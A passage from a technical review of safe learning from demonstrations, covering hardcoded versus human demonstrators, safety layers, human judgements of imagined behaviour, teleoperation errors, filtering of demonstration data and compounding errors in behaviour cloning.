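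The experimenter can also count errors exactly, because the simulator records every collision, including ones that a human driver might not report. On a small grid, the experimenter can also check what the agent would do in states it has never visited. In Poisoned Apple, ordinary retraining and EWC both produced agents that completed every episode safely but still preferred an unsafe action in 7% of the listed states.

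### What the substitution hides

An experimenter who can write the hardcoded demonstrator for the cart already knows the safety rule and can also give the agent the list of 53 allowed moves. The agent then needs no demonstrations to be safe. Cheng et al. and Anisimov et al. both build the rule into training in this way, so their results are not evidence about learning safety from demonstrations. PI-SRL is a closer test because its agent gets the controller's actions without the rule behind them. A prototype meant to study demonstrations should likewise give the agent only the recorded states and actions.

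The experimenter may also have the rule wrong. In their survey, García and Fernández describe a method that relies on a function marking forbidden states, and they list as a drawback that this function is hard to define correctly. If an experimenter overlooks a hazard, it will be missing from the simulator, the demonstrator and the error count, so the results will not show it.

A program doesn't tire or become inconsistent. A deterministic program takes the same action every time it reaches a given state, so the agent has only one action per state to learn. A person may take several actions in the same state, some safer than others.

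A program can also supply an action in any state. The experimenter can start the cart in each of the 15 safe squares before the goal and record the program's action, which removes gaps in coverage. PI-SRL needs actions during the task, because the controller must take over whenever the agent reaches an unfamiliar state. A human in that role would have to be ready to take control of the helicopter at any of the 6,000 steps in an episode.

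Finally, the program and the agent usually receive the same description of the state, so a prototype cannot reveal what goes wrong when a human reacts to something the agent cannot detect, such as a siren.

### What a prototype can show

If an agent copies a perfect demonstrator in a simple prototype world and still makes errors, then error-free demonstrations alone do not make the agent safe. The steering experiment with PI-SRL is an example. Researchers can also use a prototype to compare learning algorithms fairly and find mistakes in the algorithms' code before anyone runs them on a real machine.

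A success with a hardcoded algorithm proves less than a failure. If an agent copies the top-row route and makes no errors in 10,000 trips, that shows the learning method can work with consistent demonstrations, full coverage and a known safety rule, but not that a human could provide such demonstrations or that the method would work where nobody can write the rule down.

If an agent fails after copying a hardcoded program, the cause may be the program's narrow demonstrations. A program that always takes the same route never shows the agent how to recover from a mistake, whereas a human who sometimes wandered off course and came back would.

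### Adding errors on purpose

Giving the hardcoded demonstrator a controlled error rate can make a prototype more realistic. For example, in every square with a forbidden move, the program could take one with a probability of 1% and record each error in a hidden log. The top-row route passes through only one such square, the start, so about 10 trips in 1,000 would end in a fall. The 7-move route also passes through the two squares above the ice, so about 30 trips in 1,000 would.

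After the hand-over, only an agent that copies the demonstrator's frequencies should repeat these errors, and it should do so at about the demonstrator's rate. A different result would suggest a mistake in the code or something unexpected in the learning method. The experimenter could then delete the logged errors from the training data, retrain the agent and see whether the falls stop.

A second version of the test could make the demonstrator err every time in one rarely visited square, for instance by always driving onto the ice from row 3, column 2. Any faithful copy would repeat the error, but only when the agent reached that square, so the experimenter should start some test episodes there.

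The closest published experiment is García and Fernández's test of flawed starting policies in the helicopter task. When PI-SRL started from a policy that crashed occasionally, it still learned to fly almost optimally, but it crashed more often while learning than when it started from a safe policy. When it started from a policy that crashed in nearly every episode, it improved somewhat and then plateaued. The flawed policies also flew worse in general, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the crashes from the effect of poor flying. Adding errors to an otherwise unchanged demonstrator would separate them, but choosing which errors to add, and how often, would require recordings of people.

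## Why do real tasks call for human demonstrations?

The argument for using human demonstrators in real tasks is that nobody can list every unsafe state in advance, that a simulator will leave some of them out, and that people can often act safely without being able to state the rule they are following.

The cart's experimenter could list seven forbidden moves because the map shows every hazard. A delivery robot on a busy pavement has no such map. It could trip a pedestrian, block a wheelchair ramp or startle a dog into the road, and a programmer who thought of these would still miss others. Saunders and colleagues argue that hand-coding a program to recognise and prevent dangerous actions does not scale to complex tasks because the accidents are too diverse. They don't test this claim, but they mention Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which fits it. Tay reproduced thousands of offensive tweets before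 Microsoft withdrew it, and a list of forbidden words would not have caught every offensive sentence.

Saunders and colleagues had doubts about simulators because people adapt. A simulated pedestrian can follow recorded walking patterns, but a real one may notice that the robot always stops and start stepping in front of it. To predict this, a simulator would have to reproduce human strategic reasoning, which they considered a major open problem in AI in 2017. The objection is weaker now that language models have become much better at imitating people, but a simulator would still have to predict how people react to a machine they have never encountered.

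The best evidence for the third claim comes from model helicopters. Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, explain that a flip is hard to specify by hand because the programmer has to write a path that counts as a flip and that the helicopter can physically fly, which takes an accurate model of how it moves throughout the flip. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, describe many failed attempts to write such a path for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. When they derived the path from a pilot's demonstrations instead, the helicopter flew the manoeuvre on the first try.

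This shows that the pilot knew how to fly something that the engineers could not write down. It doesn't show that they couldn't say what was unsafe, since "don't hit the ground" is easy to write. In the pavement example, the programmer can't write down how to do the task or what is unsafe.

### Learning without deliberate exploration

The helicopter researchers also wanted to avoid dangerous exploration. The E³ algorithm was known to find a near-optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps, but it did so by steering towards states it had little data on, and for a helicopter some of those states are crashes.

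In *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2005) used a three-step algorithm to prove that a teacher's demonstrations can make deliberate exploration unnecessary.

1. A teacher performs the task many times while a computer records the states, actions and total reward.
2. The computer uses all the recordings so far to estimate how the system responds to each action, then finds a policy that is nearly optimal according to this model.
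3. The computer runs that policy on the real system. If it earns about as much reward as the teacher, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, the computer adds the new recordings to the old ones and returns to step 2.

The computer always runs the policy that looks best at the time, and never visits a state merely to learn about it.

In the proof, the model predicts the teacher's reward accurately after enough demonstrations. The computer could have chosen the teacher's policy, so the policy it does choose must have at least as high a predicted reward. If that policy does much worse than the teacher's in reality, the model must be wrong about some part of the system that the policy reaches, and the failed run supplies data about that part. This can happen only a limited number of times before the model is accurate enough. With high probability, the algorithm therefore ends with a policy whose expected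 reward is at most a chosen amount α below the teacher's.

The guarantee covers the final policy's reward, not the safety of the test runs. Suppose the model is based only on top-row trips and treats the ice as ordinary ground. The direct route along row 3 then appears to be the best policy. The cart falls on its first test run, and the algorithm adds the fall to its data.

Abbeel and Ng argue that policies aimed at reward are gentler in practice than policies aimed at exploration. None of the dozens of reward-seeking policies they had flown ever deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth. Their first crash happened when a human pilot did this to explore the helicopter's limits, pushing the control sticks to their extremes, and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air. Demonstrators therefore face a conflict, because a good model needs varied data but safety requires caution. In the later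 work, the pilot still made varied, sudden stick movements during 20 minutes of flight to provide data for the basic model.

The theorem doesn't require an error-free teacher either. Abbeel and Ng note that even bad demonstrations can be enough if they visit good parts of the state space. Their result supports using demonstrations in place of exploration, but it doesn't support the no-error rule.

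The number of demonstrations in the proof is also far beyond what anyone could collect. For a grid of 24 squares with four actions, trips of 10 moves, rewards between 0 and 1 per move, and α set to 1, the formula gives about 500 trillion demonstrations for 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and the theorem's main result is that the number grows only polynomially with the size of the task. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) points out that the guarantee holds only when demonstrations are abundant. The number required grows as 1/ε³, where ε is the acceptable error, and the number of interactions with the system grows as 1/ε⁵, so halving the acceptable error takes 8 times as many demonstrations and 32 times as many interactions.

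In practice, Abbeel and colleagues needed about 10 demonstrations of each manoeuvre, and used the best five or so. They acknowledge that a similar theoretical guarantee assumes a model that can match the real dynamics exactly, which is very unlikely for a helicopter. The procedure still worked, and adding data from the helicopter's own flights cut its typical position error in one air show from 3.29 metres to 1.75. A safety pilot was present throughout, and the computer had control only while he held down a switch.

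García and Fernández warn that the quality of the teacher's demonstrations heavily limits learners of this kind. The helicopter is a partial exception, because its pilot agreed that it flew better than he had in his demonstrations. Those demonstrations were imperfect in different ways, which let the algorithm infer the path he was trying to fly.

### Dangers that a sensor can measure

Some tasks need no demonstrations because a sensor can measure the danger. In a data centre, temperatures and pressures must stay below fixed limits, and a robot arm must not exceed certain angles and torques. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) introduces a "safety layer" for such systems. Like the control barrier functions of Cheng and colleagues, the layer makes the smallest correction to the agent's action that keeps the system within its limits. But it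 learns the effects of actions entirely from data, so no engineer has to write a model.

Let c(s) be the measured quantity in state s and C its upper limit. A small neural network estimates g(s), the change in the quantity per unit of action a:

c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a

If the predicted value is above the limit C, the layer changes the action just enough to bring the prediction back to C. Suppose a room is at 24°C, the limit is 25°C, and each unit of action warms the room by 2°C. If the agent proposes an action of 1, the predicted temperature is 26°C, so the layer lowers the action to 0.5. This simple calculation works when at most one limit matters at a time, which Dalal and colleagues assume.

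They tested the layer in four simulated tasks where a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without crossing a boundary. For each task they trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions, then trained an agent with the layer, and repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds. The agent never crossed a boundary. They also trained agents without the layer, penalising them for coming near the boundary, and tried six widths for the penalty zone. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended with the agent crossing the boundary.

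Nobody demonstrated these tasks, but people chose the quantities to measure, the limits and the safety margin. The ball had to stay between 0 and 1, and the layer started correcting it at 0.1 and 0.9 because a moving object needs room to turn back. The perfect record does not count the 1,000 random episodes, which ended whenever the agent broke a limit. In a real plant, a conservative backup controller would have to take over at that point, so the method still relies on a safe policy that somebody has already built.

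Recordings of human operators could replace the random data, as Dalal and colleagues had in mind. But careful operators may produce poor data for this purpose. If an operator always keeps the room at 22°C, the recordings contain little information about what happens near 25°C. When Dalal and colleagues repeated one random action throughout each episode instead of varying it, the network made more accurate predictions but the safety layer worked less well. They concluded that variety in the data mattered more than prediction accuracy.

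The layer looks only one step ahead, so it suits systems where one or a few corrections can reverse a dangerous trend. It doesn't help with harms that no sensor can measure, such as an offensive tweet.

### Judging behaviour before it happens

A person who can't do a task may still recognise when it is going wrong. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method that uses this ability.

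1. A computer learns to predict how the world responds to actions. Its data can come from random behaviour or from an expert's safe demonstrations.
2. It uses these predictions to generate imaginary behaviour, and a person gives each step a reward.
3. A neural network learns to predict the person's rewards.
4. Once the person is satisfied with the network, the agent begins to act. It plans ahead using both sets of predictions and avoids states it expects the person to dislike.

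The computer searches for four kinds of imaginary behaviour for a person to judge. Behaviour with the lowest predicted rewards is likely to include unsafe states. Behaviour with the highest predicted rewards lets the person catch cases where the network wrongly predicts a high reward. The other two kinds are behaviour whose predicted reward is uncertain and behaviour unlike anything in the network's training data.

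In one test of ReQueST, an agent had to cross a square while avoiding a trap. Leike and Reddy started it in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, close to the trap, during testing. As the number of labels grew, its crash rate fell from about 90% to zero, though it reached its goal only about 60% to 80% of the time. Methods that learned from behaviour in the training environment kept crashing in 70% to 90% of attempts because they had never learned about the trap. In a racing game played from images, the ReQueST agent stayed off the grass much better than the other methods.

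Both tests used programs in place of people, so the results don't measure how reliably a person would label imaginary behaviour. The method also depends on realistic predictions. If the computer's data cover only top-row trips, it may show the cart crossing the ice unharmed, and the person will approve. Random driving would reveal the ice but would mean losing some carts. Leike and Reddy acknowledge that good prediction models can be hard to obtain for tasks with complex images and dynamics. ReQueST uses human judgements about what is dangerous instead of demonstrations of what to do, but it may still need demonstrations to learn how the world works.

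### Safe policies from other sources

Like PI-SRL, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a safe but mediocre policy. This policy need not come from a person, and in the experiments it came from a simulator or stored data. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, gives each harmful event a cost and keeps the expected total cost of an episode within a budget, d.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes that action and the conservative policy controls the rest of the episode. The estimate is higher where SOOPER's model of the world is uncertain. If the sum reaches the budget d, the conservative policy acts instead. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. The agent may act if the estimate is 5, which brings the total to 9, but the conservative policy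 takes over if the estimate is 7, which brings it to 11.

Between real episodes, the agent practises in the learned model. A practice episode ends as soon as the conservative policy would take over, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned. It therefore learns to avoid the takeover when it can safely earn more itself. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every real episode respects the budget and the agent's performance approaches the best the budget allows.

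SOOPER was also tested on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while its controller acted 60 times a second. The car started from a conservative policy that came from a physics simulator, with no human demonstrations. In five training runs, it roughly doubled its reward and stayed within its safety budget throughout. This is a counterexample to the claim that real tasks require human demonstrations.

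Wendl and colleagues, however, assume that the conservative policy is safe. If engineers build it in a simulator, they have to know how wrong the simulator could be, which is feasible for a toy car and three tyres but much harder for a street full of people. If they build it from stored data, someone or something must have controlled the system while that data was recorded.

The budget also permits errors. If a collision costs 1 and the budget is 0.1, the agent may collide once every ten episodes on average. The proof would not cover a budget of zero, because it requires the best policy's expected cost to be strictly below the budget. The no-error rule would need limits on particular states, which Wendl and colleagues leave for future work.

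### When are demonstrations needed?

Demonstrations are needed when a person can do the task safely and nothing else supplies the same knowledge. This means no sensor can measure the danger, no model is realistic enough for people to judge behaviour in advance, and nobody has a safe controller or a simulator with a known margin of error. Driving through a crowd and lifting a frail patient out of bed are plausible examples.

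Even in these tasks, a person could let an untrained agent act and block its dangerous actions from the start. Saunders and colleagues call this kind of human intervention the only current way to prevent every catastrophe when an agent learns without a model of the world. So the argument from unlisted dangers shows that these tasks require human judgement, but demonstrations are only one way to provide it. They are more practical than blocking if an untrained agent would act dangerously so often that the person blocking it would effectively be doing the task.

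Where errors do no harm, demonstrations merely save time. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a short commentary on Abbeel and Ng's result, describes a task that requires one exact sequence of actions. With four actions to choose from at each of 10 steps, there are about a million sequences to try, but a learner could memorise the right one from a single demonstration. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) found that a small set of demonstrations made learning about ten times faster on simulated robot tasks such as stacking blocks.

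A program can sometimes find the demonstrations itself. *Learning from Demonstration without Demonstrations* (Blau, Morere and Francis, 2021) uses a search algorithm to find successful sequences, then trains the starting policy on them. But the search is itself exploration, so it doesn't solve the safety problem on a real machine.

Other tasks are too fast for a person to demonstrate. Saunders and colleagues rule out human intervention in inherently high-speed tasks for the same reason. They slowed their Atari games down while a human was watching, and a demonstrator could do the same with many computer tasks, but nobody can slow down a falling helicopter.

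There are also tasks that few people, or none, can do. Only exceptional pilots can fly chaos, a manoeuvre in which a helicopter flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis. Abbeel and colleagues' helicopter flew this manoeuvre after learning from demonstrations of ordinary flips. They wrote a controller that handled the spin separately, so the flips could follow the same pattern whichever way the nose pointed. Demonstrations of an easier task can therefore help if engineers understand how it relates to the harder one. If they don't, and nobody can measure or simulate the dangers either, none of these methods provides a safe start, and the agent should not take control.

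## What errors can human demonstrations contain?

People can demonstrate a task even when nobody can list its dangers, but they make mistakes that a correct hardcoded program does not. These mistakes have at least six causes.

| Cause | Example | Effect on an agent that copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse of attention | A driver glances at her phone and drifts out of her lane | It drifts now and then, or never if it always takes the most common action |
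| Misjudged risk | A forklift driver corners too fast with a high load, which happens to stay on | It corners at that speed every time and eventually drops a load |
| Ignorance of a hazard | A nurse gives two drugs without knowing that they are dangerous together | It gives both drugs to every similar patient |
| Habit that breaks a rule without visible harm | A warehouse driver never slows down at a blind corner | It never slows down there either, and one day somebody is behind the corner |
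| Inconsistency between people | Half the drivers pass a fallen branch on the left and half on the right | If it averages their steering, it hits the branch |
| Fault of the control interface | A delayed video picture makes a robot's operator overshoot and knock over a glass | It overshoots too, although its own picture has no delay |

Slips are scattered, so other recordings of the same situation usually show the correct action. Mistakes caused by ignorance or habit are more dangerous because they recur. A person who doesn't know about a hazard makes the same mistake every time, and colleagues with the same training probably make it too. More demonstrations dilute the slips but make a shared mistake look like normal practice.

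### People in a simple safety test

People fail to act safely even in a game with simple rules. Partnership on AI's *Introducing SafeLife* presents a grid game for testing whether learning agents avoid unwanted side effects. Each cell is alive or dead. A living cell survives a step if it has two or three living neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The player creates and destroys cells to build or remove patterns, but should leave the green patterns alone.

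A player can easily do damage by accident, even without directly changing the cells that die. A 2-by-2 block of living cells is stable because each cell has three living neighbours. If the player creates a living cell right beside the block, two of the block's cells then have four living neighbours, and both die on the next step.

People can also play the levels in the SafeLife benchmark, and according to Partnership on AI's *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*, it is "hardly the case that humans always act safely". The announcement gives no human scores, so it is evidence that people sometimes act unsafely but not of how often they do. AI agents at the time fell far short of the human standard, so people were still the better demonstrators.

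### Errors that come from the controls

Most robot demonstrations come from teleoperation, in which an operator moves the robot from a distance while watching it directly, on a screen, or in a headset. Faulty equipment can cause errors that the operator would not make by hand.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) measured the effect of delay in a simulator. Operators needed about 13 seconds to bring a robot's hand to a 2 cm target, 26 seconds with an extra delay of 200 milliseconds, and about 62 seconds with an extra 800 milliseconds. A delayed operator notices an overshoot only after it has happened, waits for the picture to catch up, and then steers back. The team also found software filters that took less than 0.01 milliseconds to run but delayed the robot's motion by more than 200 milliseconds, so an engineer who timed only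 the software would miss the delay.

Rigid controls can also produce high contact forces. When a robot opens a door, its hand has to follow the arc of the hinge, and a controller that holds strictly to the operator's path pushes against the door wherever that path departs from the arc. Maniformer reports a peak force of 120.5 newtons with rigid control and 34.6 newtons with a controller that yields to contact, though these figures come from representative runs and are not averages. Because force can injure people, they bear on safety more directly than most measurements in this field.

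Controls can also be too sensitive. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), an operator fitting together a Tower of Hanoi puzzle succeeded about 40% of the time at the default sensitivity. High sensitivity brought the robot to the target faster but made it overshoot and wobble. Low sensitivity led to more successes and fewer attempts.

Experimenters can discard the failed attempts before training, so an operator who failed three times in five can still produce a set of demonstrations that all succeed. This is harmless for a puzzle. But if the task were inserting a needle into a patient, the failures would have broken the no-error rule before anyone removed them from the data.

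Discarding failures does not remove every trace of bad controls either. Maniformer trained policies to move blocks using sets of 100 demonstrations, up to 80 of which contained pauses and detours. The policies reproduced about 90% of the extra distance from the detours. With 80 such demonstrations, a run took 32.6 seconds instead of 25.3.

*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) compares two policies for fitting gears together, trained on equal numbers of successful demonstrations. One policy, trained on demonstrations in which a program helped the operator steer, grasped the gear in 19 of 20 attempts and inserted it in 9. The other, trained on demonstrations the operator steered alone, grasped the gear in 6 attempts and never inserted it. Successful demonstrations can therefore differ greatly in what an agent can learn from them. These results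 concern speed and task success, however, and a detour is a safety error only if it passes too close to something.

### Differences between people

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), better known as robomimic, measured how much the operator's skill matters. Two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators controlled simulated robot arms, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. Mandlekar and colleagues then trained policies on each pair's demonstrations, using both plain behaviour cloning and a version whose network also remembers earlier observations. The table shows how often the policies put a can into a bin and fitted a square nut onto a rod.

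| Source of the demonstrations | Can, plain | Can, with memory | Nut, plain | Nut, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced pair | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| Adequate pair | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
| Experienced pair | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |
| Inexperienced and experienced pairs | 76% | 100% | 47% | 73% |

The demonstrators' skill mattered most in the nut task, which needs more precision. Adding the inexperienced pair's demonstrations to the experienced pair's made plain behaviour cloning worse but helped the network with memory, probably because it then had 200 demonstrations instead of 100. So whether weak demonstrations hurt depends partly on the learning method.

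Mandlekar and colleagues also tested whether algorithms can learn from recorded failures. For each starting position of the can, the data contained one successful and one failed human attempt, and a reward marked the successful one. Plain behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards, succeeded 64% of the time. BCQ and CQL, two algorithms built to learn from recorded rewards, succeeded 45% and 6% of the time, and the best of the six algorithms reached 75%. In principle, recording outcomes lets an agent avoid copying errors, but two of the standard methods of 2021 had this information and still did worse than behaviour cloning.

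None of these figures measures safety errors, because a policy that knocks the can onto the floor and one that merely runs out of time both count as failures.

In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 novices and 4 experts to put a mug into a box with a simulated robot hand. The experts succeeded in 90% of trials. Six of the novices saw the hand in its real shape, as the experts did, and succeeded in 53%. Another six saw only dots at its joints and fingertips, with the thumb and index finger highlighted, and succeeded in 74%. The groups were too small for statistical tests.

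Yamaguchi and colleagues then trained policies on 100 successful demonstrations each. When the policy observed the scene as a 3D point cloud, the highlighted group's demonstrations produced the worst of the novice policies, with 46% success. When it observed the positions of the same dots and of the mug, they produced the best, with 57% success, but by only one percentage point. The quality of a demonstration therefore depends partly on whether the agent can observe what the demonstrator was looking at.

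People also differ in how often they think a robot needs correcting. In *I3L* (2026), three operators supervised a robot learning to hang up mugs and took over when they saw fit. In the first round, their interventions made up 16%, 35% and 16% of the data. Each operator was training a separate policy, so some of the difference may come from the policies.

### When the human is right and the record still misleads

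A correct demonstration can still mislead the agent if the demonstrator acts on something the agent cannot observe, like the siren in the earlier example. Maniformer measured this effect with a task in which a robot had to pick up a block with whichever hand was nearer, but the block lay outside the robot's view.

In one set of demonstrations, the operator stood in the room, saw the block and immediately used the correct hand. A policy trained on this set chose the correct hand 50% of the time, no better than chance. In another set, the operator saw only the robot's camera images and made the robot lean over to look before choosing. That policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. Sharing the robot's view was not enough by itself. When operators had only that view but already knew where the block was and did not look, the policy chose correctly only 53% of the time.

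More demonstrations without the look would not have helped, because they would have lacked the same information. Here the wrong choice caused only a failed grasp, but a car that fails to brake for a siren could hit an ambulance.

A related problem is causal confusion, in which the agent has not learned which observations caused the human's actions. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, distinguishes this from missing information because the agent and the human observe the same things.

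de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light is on in almost every frame where the driver is braking, so a network can predict braking very accurately from the light alone. On the road the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network does not brake until the light is on. It drives on towards the pedestrian, although the human braked correctly every time. Covering the dashboard in the training pictures would solve the problem, so in this case the agent learns better from less information.

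To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in five simple control tasks and video games. Programs supplied the demonstrations. Policies with the extra input predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings they had not trained on. But when they acted for themselves, they either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as policies without that input or failed completely. In the game Pong, the policy with the extra input scored worse even though it predicted the expert's actions better, so a test on recordings alone would have favoured the wrong policy.

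They also cite results from a realistic driving simulator, where the extra input was the car's own recent path. The policy with this input predicted the recorded driving better than the policy without it, but it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4. The results varied widely between runs, but this is one of the few comparisons in this literature that counts collisions, which would be safety errors in a real car.

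*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2025) trained a policy on a real robot to take a book from a shelf. The demonstrators pulled the book out horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. In the recordings, the horizontal pull happened to be more common in front of a white background. In tests with a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, and the top book fell. The policy succeeded only 44% of the time.

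De Haan and colleagues propose first training one network that can act on any subset of the inputs. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, and each is a guess about what caused the expert's actions. The method then narrows down the guesses by asking the expert what to do in selected states, or by letting the network act in trial runs and comparing the rewards. In two of the control tasks, a few dozen trial runs almost removed the effect of the misleading input. Asking the expert did not work in the video games, which leaves only the trial runs. In a real car, a trial run could test the guess that the expert brakes because of the light, and the car would not brake.

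### Reviewing, cutting and weighting demonstrations

An independent reviewer is most useful if they don't share the demonstrator's blind spots. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If both trained on the same ward as the nurse, both may miss the dangerous pair of drugs every time. Review also takes a lot of work. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes robot data selection as still largely manual and reliant on rules of thumb. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) proposes assessing each episode during collection and giving the operator feedback, so they can improve before recording hundreds more.

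A reviewer who finds an error can fix that part of the episode and keep the rest. In the earlier example of a driver who drifts towards a cyclist and steers back, the reviewer can cut the drift and keep the correction, or relabel the drift with the steering the driver should have used. The agent then learns to steer back from a drift without learning to drift. But relabelling requires knowing the right action at each moment, which is harder than seeing that an action was wrong.

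An experimenter can also give more weight to reliable demonstrators, or let several of them vote. Suppose five drivers each slip on 2% of their visits to a certain square, independently of one another. At least three would slip together only about once in 13,000 visits, so the majority's action is almost always safe. Voting doesn't correct a bad habit that all five share. Weighting requires somebody to rate the demonstrations, which is tedious and expensive for large datasets, as Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) point out in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*.

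Programs can do some of this work. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) ranks demonstrations by the frequencies in their movements, which show the inefficient control typical of beginners. *Learning from the Best* (2026) favours smooth demonstrations. On a task where two robot arms pass a hammer between them, a policy trained on 50 of the 300 demonstrations had a 16% higher success rate.

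Chen and colleagues use the agent's own results to judge the demonstrations.

1. They train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. They run it and record which runs succeed.
3. They train a classifier to tell the states in successful runs from those in failed ones.
4. They discard the demonstrations that look more like the failures, and train a new policy on the rest.

This raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points. It can catch problems that are hard for people to see because all the demonstrations succeeded when a human performed them. For instance, one person picked up a spoon by the edge of its head, a grip that is prone to slip when a robot copies it.

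CUPID (Agia et al.) estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the actions the policy took in successful and failed runs. It then removes the demonstrations that did the most harm. In the bookshelf task, this raised the success rate from 44% to 84%.

Both methods need trial runs of the agent before anyone has filtered the data. Chen and colleagues found that fewer than 100 runs can be enough, and Agia and colleagues used 25 per task on real robots. These runs do little harm when a failure means a dropped spoon, but when a failure is a safety error, they may cause the errors that the filter should prevent, unless a good simulator is available.

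*Safety Correction from Baseline* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2022) leaves the original policy unchanged and trains a second agent to imitate it while learning to avoid violations. The paper distinguishes learning "safety" from learning "safely", and its method aims only for "safety", so violations can happen during training. The method also needs a signal that marks each violation, which nobody can provide for an unrecognised error.

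### The limits of filtering

A filter removes only errors that a reviewer, a formula or a trial run can detect. A formula that rewards smooth motion may miss a forklift driver who corners smoothly but too fast. A trial run on a dry road does not expose a habit that is dangerous on ice. The method in *Quality over Quantity* scores each demonstration by how much it helps a policy predict a small set of approved demonstrations, so any error in that set becomes part of the standard for judging the rest.

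Filters can also remove demonstrations that the agent needs. Agia and colleagues recorded demonstrations of moving a bin under a shelf, either by sliding it or by first picking it up and putting it down nearer. Twice as many showed sliding. They then changed how the weight was distributed in the bin, which made sliding unreliable but was impossible to see. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. Two filters based on apparent quality did not solve the problem, because the pick-up demonstrations varied more and so looked worse. CUPID kept more of them, and its policies succeeded 84% to 88% of the time.

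Human ratings of quality can mislead in the same way. On the robomimic tasks, policies trained on the demonstrations CUPID selected did as well as or better than policies trained with a filter that kept more of the highly rated demonstrations. On the nut task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

The bin experiment concerned two strategies, but filtering can also remove recoveries from danger for the same reason. They are rare, because careful people seldom get into danger, and they often involve sudden movements that a smoothness filter would rank near the bottom. Suppose a gust sometimes pushes the cart from the top row to the square just above the ice, and the human drives straight back up. If a reviewer deletes every trip that came within one square of the ice, the agent will have no example of what to do when the same gust eventually pushes it there.

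Filtering also makes the record weaker evidence about the human. If a reviewer deletes 3 falls from 300 trips, the remaining 297 contain no falls, but the 3/n bound does not apply to them because they were selected for being safe. The estimated error rate from the full record is about 1%, so anyone judging the demonstrator has to keep the deleted trips on file.

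## Is a policy copied from safe demonstrations itself safe?

A policy copied from human demonstrations can be unsafe even if the human made none of the errors described above and the recordings contain only safe behaviour. No copy is perfect, and one small mistake can take the agent into a state that the human never visited.

### How behaviour cloning works

Behaviour cloning turns the recordings into an ordinary prediction problem.

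1. The experimenter splits the recordings into pairs, each consisting of a state and the action the human took in it, and sets some pairs aside for testing.
2. A neural network takes a state as input and outputs a probability for each action.
3. A loss function measures how far each output is from the human's choice. A common one is the log loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the human's action. The loss is 0.1 if p is 90% and 2.3 if p is 10%.
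4. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss.
5. The experimenter checks the network on the test pairs and then lets it act.

The check in step 5 covers only states that the human visited, but an agent's actions affect which states it reaches. The check would be enough for a program that reads separate handwritten letters, because misreading one letter doesn't change the next. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that ignoring this difference leads to compounding errors, in which one mistake makes further mistakes more likely.

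### What one departure can lead to

A copy's small chance of departing from the human's behaviour at each step adds up over an episode, just as a small chance of catastrophe does. If that chance is 0.1% per step, 63% of 1,000-step episodes contain at least one departure. Cutting it to 0.01% still leaves a departure in about 10% of episodes.

A departure can be safe in itself but lead to an unsafe action. Suppose the cart is following the top-row route and wrongly moves down in column 4. It is still intact, but it is now in row 2, directly above the ice. The recordings contain no action for this square, so the network has to generalise from others. If it treats squares in the same row as similar, it has only two human examples, going up in column 1 and down in column 6. Column 4 is closer to column 6, so the network would send the cart down onto the ice.

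Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, found a harmless version of this problem in Super Mario Bros. They cloned a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The copy sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, where it had no example to follow, and often got stuck there. More recordings of the planner did not help, because the planner never got stuck.

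Causal confusion can also make one mistake lead directly to the next. In an example from *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), a self-driving car has learned to repeat its previous action. If it fails to brake at one step as it approaches a yellow light, it is less likely to brake at the next.

### How the cost grows with the length of the task

Ross and Bagnell's bound limits how much worse the copy can perform than the human. Suppose an episode has T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability per step that the copy chooses a different action from the human in the states the human visits. The bound then follows from a three-part argument.

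1. The chance of at least one departure during the episode is at most εT, the sum of the chances at each step.
2. Until the first departure, the copy does exactly what the human would have done, so it adds no cost.
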